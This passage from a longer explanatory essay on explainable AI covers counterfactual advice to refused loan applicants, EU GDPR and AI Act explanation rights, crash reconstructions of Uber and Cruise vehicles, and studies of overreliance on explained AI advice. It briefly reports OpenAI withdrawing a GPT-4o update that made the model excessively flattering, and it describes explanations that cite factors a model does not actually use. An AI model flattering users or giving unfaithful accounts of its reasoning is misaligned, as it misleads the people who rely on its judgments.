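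A compatibility score covers only questions that have a right answer. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The change would have misled someone who had learned to treat the chatbot's praise as a sign of good work, even if every factual answer had stayed the same. Release notes usually list what a new version does better, but users who rely on their experience of the old version need a list of what the new one does worse or differently more.

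## What else are explanations of single decisions good for?

An explanation of a single decision may be useful even if it teaches the user nothing general about the system. Martens and colleagues list five purposes of explanations: winning acceptance for a system, justifying its individual decisions, revealing faulty reasoning, improving the model, and long-term learning. Only long-term learning clearly requires a lasting mental model. A woman whose bank refuses her a loan, for example, may apply only once or twice in her life, so she has little reason to learn how the bank's software treats other people. She wants to know whether it used the right facts about her and what she could change.

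### Contesting a decision and learning what to change

An applicant who wants to contest a bank's refusal needs to know which facts counted against her. If the explanation mentions debts of \$12,000 and she owes only \$2,000, she can ask the bank to correct its records without knowing how the software weighs anyone else's debts.

The explanation does have to be faithful. In an example from Martens and colleagues, an explanation cites "employment stability" when the model doesn't use it. An applicant who believed this might stay in a job she dislikes for nothing. They also warn that estimated SHAP explanations, like LIME's, can change from one run to the next.

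To find out what she could change, she needs a counterfactual explanation. Suppose the software computes a score from her income $I$ and debt $D$, both in thousands of dollars, and approves the loan if

$$0.5\,I - D \ge 10$$

She earns \$40,000 and owes \$12,000, so her score is 20 − 12 = 8. The bank can truthfully tell her that it would have approved the loan if she had owed \$10,000. She spends a year paying off \$2,000 and applies again. Meanwhile, the bank has retrained the model on newer data, and the weight on income has fallen from 0.5 to 0.45. Her score is now 18 − 10 = 8, and the bank refuses her again.

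Kaivalya Rawal, Ece Kamar and Himabindu Lakkaraju showed in 2020 that updates like this can easily invalidate such advice. Lakkaraju and other colleagues then proposed a method that looks for advice that would survive a range of possible updates. It chooses the changed application $x'$ that minimises

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\bigl(f_{\theta+\delta}(x')\bigr)+\lambda\,c(x,x')$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's current weights, $\Delta$ is the set of changes $\delta$ that the method guards against, $\ell$ is large when the model would refuse the application, and $c$ is the effort of changing the present application $x$ into $x'$. The number $\lambda$ sets how much that effort matters. If the bank expects the weight on income to stay between 0.45 and 0.55, the safe advice is to reduce the debt to \$8,000. She would have to pay off twice as much, and the model could still refuse her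 application if the weight fell below 0.45.

A bank could instead promise to honour its advice for a year. The applicant would then bear none of the risk of a model update, but the bank might have to make loans that its new model classifies as bad.

Counterfactual advice also assumes that everything else stays the same. If she pays off the debt with her savings, and the model counts savings, her score may not rise as predicted.

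### What European law requires

In the EU, a person may have a legal right to an explanation of this kind. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. The Austrian court that referred the case noted that the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

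The Court held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of decisions like this. Its main purpose is to let them give their view and contest the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand either. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is what a counterfactual explanation does.

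A counterfactual explanation alone might not be enough, though. "We would have approved you if you owed \$2,000 less" leaves out most of the data the company used. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

This GDPR right covers decisions that software makes on its own. The EU's AI Act adds a right for cases where an organisation bases a decision on an AI system's output, as when a bank employee refuses a loan after reading a risk score. The Act separates what the affected person can learn from what the organisation using the system, called the deployer, must receive. The table is based on the European Commission's text of *Article 86* and *Article 13*.

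| | Article 86 | Article 13 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who explains** | The deployer, such as a bank | The provider, such as the company that developed the software |
| **To whom** | The person affected | The deployer |
| **What about** | The AI system's role in one decision, and the decision's main elements | The system's purpose, its expected accuracy, what can reduce that accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups |

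The division makes sense because the applicant wants to contest one decision, while the bank's staff have to judge when to rely on the software for hundreds of applicants. The two duties can also support each other. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) suggests that, under Article 13, providers document their explanation methods for deployers, who could use the documents to write the explanations they owe under Article 86.

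Article 13 doesn't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and the amended dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113* don't postpone it. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A bank could therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 before then. The GDPR right applies in the meantime. Article 86 applies only if no other EU law provides the same right,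 so it adds nothing for decisions that the GDPR right covers.

Neither article gives the passenger in the braking car a right to know why it braked. Article 86 covers only uses listed in Annex III, and most of the Act, including Article 13, doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules.

In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC calls for explanations detailed enough to help people recognise discrimination or other breaches of the law and complain to a regulator. An explanation of one refusal can do this if it names an unlawful reason. But if the software applies a stricter standard to women than to men with the same finances, each woman's explanation may mention only her debts. Someone would have to compare many applicants to discover the difference.

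A faithful explanation may also reveal a bad reason without anyone having to defend it. If a lender refuses someone credit, "Your postcode lowered your score" explains the refusal but doesn't justify using postcodes. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring as its example to argue for justifiable AI rather than explainable AI.

### Finding faults and reconstructing a crash

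Developers can follow up an explanation with tests that an applicant can't run. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described an image classifier whose heat maps for horses highlighted a corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its training data had a photographer's tag there, which suggested that the classifier relied on the tag. The researchers confirmed this by adding the tag to a picture of a car, which the classifier then labeled a horse.

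Explanations are less reliable when nobody knows what fault to look for. In 2022, Julius Adebayo and colleagues trained image classifiers to rely on misleading cues and found that common explanation methods often failed to reveal them, especially when the cue wasn't confined to one visible spot, such as a blurred background.

After a self-driving car crashes, investigators need to know what it detected, planned and did. Omeiza and Kunze argue in *2.8 Explainability* that such cars should be able to account for all three. They cite a recommendation by Britain's National Physical Laboratory that cars store important data from before, during and after an accident, much as an aircraft's flight recorder does.

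The investigation of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what such a record can reveal. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a human operator hit a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
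| 5.2 to 2.6 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", then chose "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and recognised an emergency, but held back from braking |
| 0.2 | Began to slow down and sounded an alert |

A passenger's screen could have shown that an object's label kept changing, but not why this mattered. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier movements to predict its path, so it took too long to work out that the woman was crossing. The screen also wouldn't have shown that Uber had programmed the car to wait a second before emergency braking, to avoid braking hard for false alarms.

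Investigators needed Uber's account of the software's design as well as the recorded data. With both, they could learn about other possible events as well as this one, because the same two design choices, which Uber later changed, could have delayed braking for other people too.

The car's data weren't enough to determine who was responsible. The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Some of the evidence about the operator came from a camera inside the car.

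Investigators also have to receive the record. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about six metres while pulling over. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to the US road safety regulator, and in 2024 admitted filing a false report.

### Do explanations lead to better joint decisions?

A doctor who sees why a classifier flagged a scan may notice that the reason is wrong and reject the result. Explanations can therefore help her make better decisions with the classifier, even if she can't predict its next result.

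In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. In a smaller 2022 meta-analysis, Max Schemmer and colleagues found that people did better with explained AI advice than with no AI, but no better than with the same kind of advice unexplained.

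Explanations can lead to overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. In 2021, Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues gave people AI advice on judging reviews and answering law-school admission questions. The AI was about as accurate as the people. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether or not the answers were right.

The effects can cancel out. Suppose a classifier answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right:

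| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without explanations** | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 |
| **With explanations** | 75 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 80 |

The doctor now accepts 90 answers instead of 80, which a company could present as greater trust, but her decisions are no better.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that explanations rarely help here because they rarely let people check the answer. A heat map on a scan shows where a tumour classifier found evidence, but the doctor must still judge whether the spot is a tumour. By contrast, if a program draws a route out of a maze, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

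Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five maze experiments with 731 people, published in 2023. In easy mazes, explanations made little difference to overreliance, because people could check the AI's answer without them. In hard mazes, people who saw the route as an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers. Explanations that took more effort to check helped less.

The researchers see overreliance partly as a choice about whether checking is worth the effort. Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time, a mistake costs \$10, and checking an answer takes effort worth \$2. Checking prevents an average loss of only \$1 per answer, so it is reasonable to accept answers unchecked. An explanation that reduces the effort to 50 cents' worth makes checking worthwhile. This account also fits the cooking-video experiment, in which explanations helped people check answers but not predict new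 ones.

The meta-analyses don't contradict this, because they included both explanations that people could easily check and many that they couldn't. But most medical and financial decisions don't have a visible solution, as a maze does. A bank employee, for example, can't tell from an explanation whether an applicant will repay a loan.

Designers can also make people think before they see the AI's answer. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance on the AI by, for example, asking people to make their own decision first. People liked these designs less than ordinary explanations.

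### Should researchers stop explaining opaque models?

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop trying to explain opaque models to users after the fact. They want experts to verify a system's outputs against established knowledge and real-world results, or developers to build models that people can understand directly.

Their main argument concerns the many explanations that come from a second, simpler model imitating the original. If the simple model matched the original completely, the original wouldn't be opaque and nobody would need the imitation. Any mismatch makes the explanation wrong somewhere, and users can't tell where. They also cite a review of 34 explanation systems from 2019 to 2021, which found that most gave shallow explanations and few let users interact with them.

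The dilemma is a good reason not to treat LIME's simple model as a description of the whole system. But an incomplete explanation can still be accurate about what the user needs to know. The dilemma also applies less to counterfactual explanations, because the bank can check them by rerunning the application with the changed details on the original model, however opaque that model is.

Verification also can't replace every explanation. A bank can check whether the people it lent to repaid, but it never learns whether a woman it refused would have repaid. Even if tests show that the bank's software is right 95% of the time, she still needs its reasons to find out whether she is among the other 5%. Martens and colleagues write that explanations "can be vital" but don't automatically make a system transparent or its use responsible.

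Models that people can understand directly are a stronger alternative where they work well enough. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that such models are often about as accurate as opaque ones for high-stakes decisions based on structured data, such as credit records. A bank that used a short points system could give every applicant the exact reasons for its decision. No comparably simple model can recognise a pedestrian in a camera image or hold a conversation.

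Afroogh and colleagues limit their critique to explanations meant mainly to build users' trust, and they accept that the same tools help developers find faults. But they include in this group explanations meant to help people contest decisions, so the disagreement matters most to the refused applicant, who can't test the model herself. She could rely on an explanation more safely if a regulator could check it by rerunning her application.
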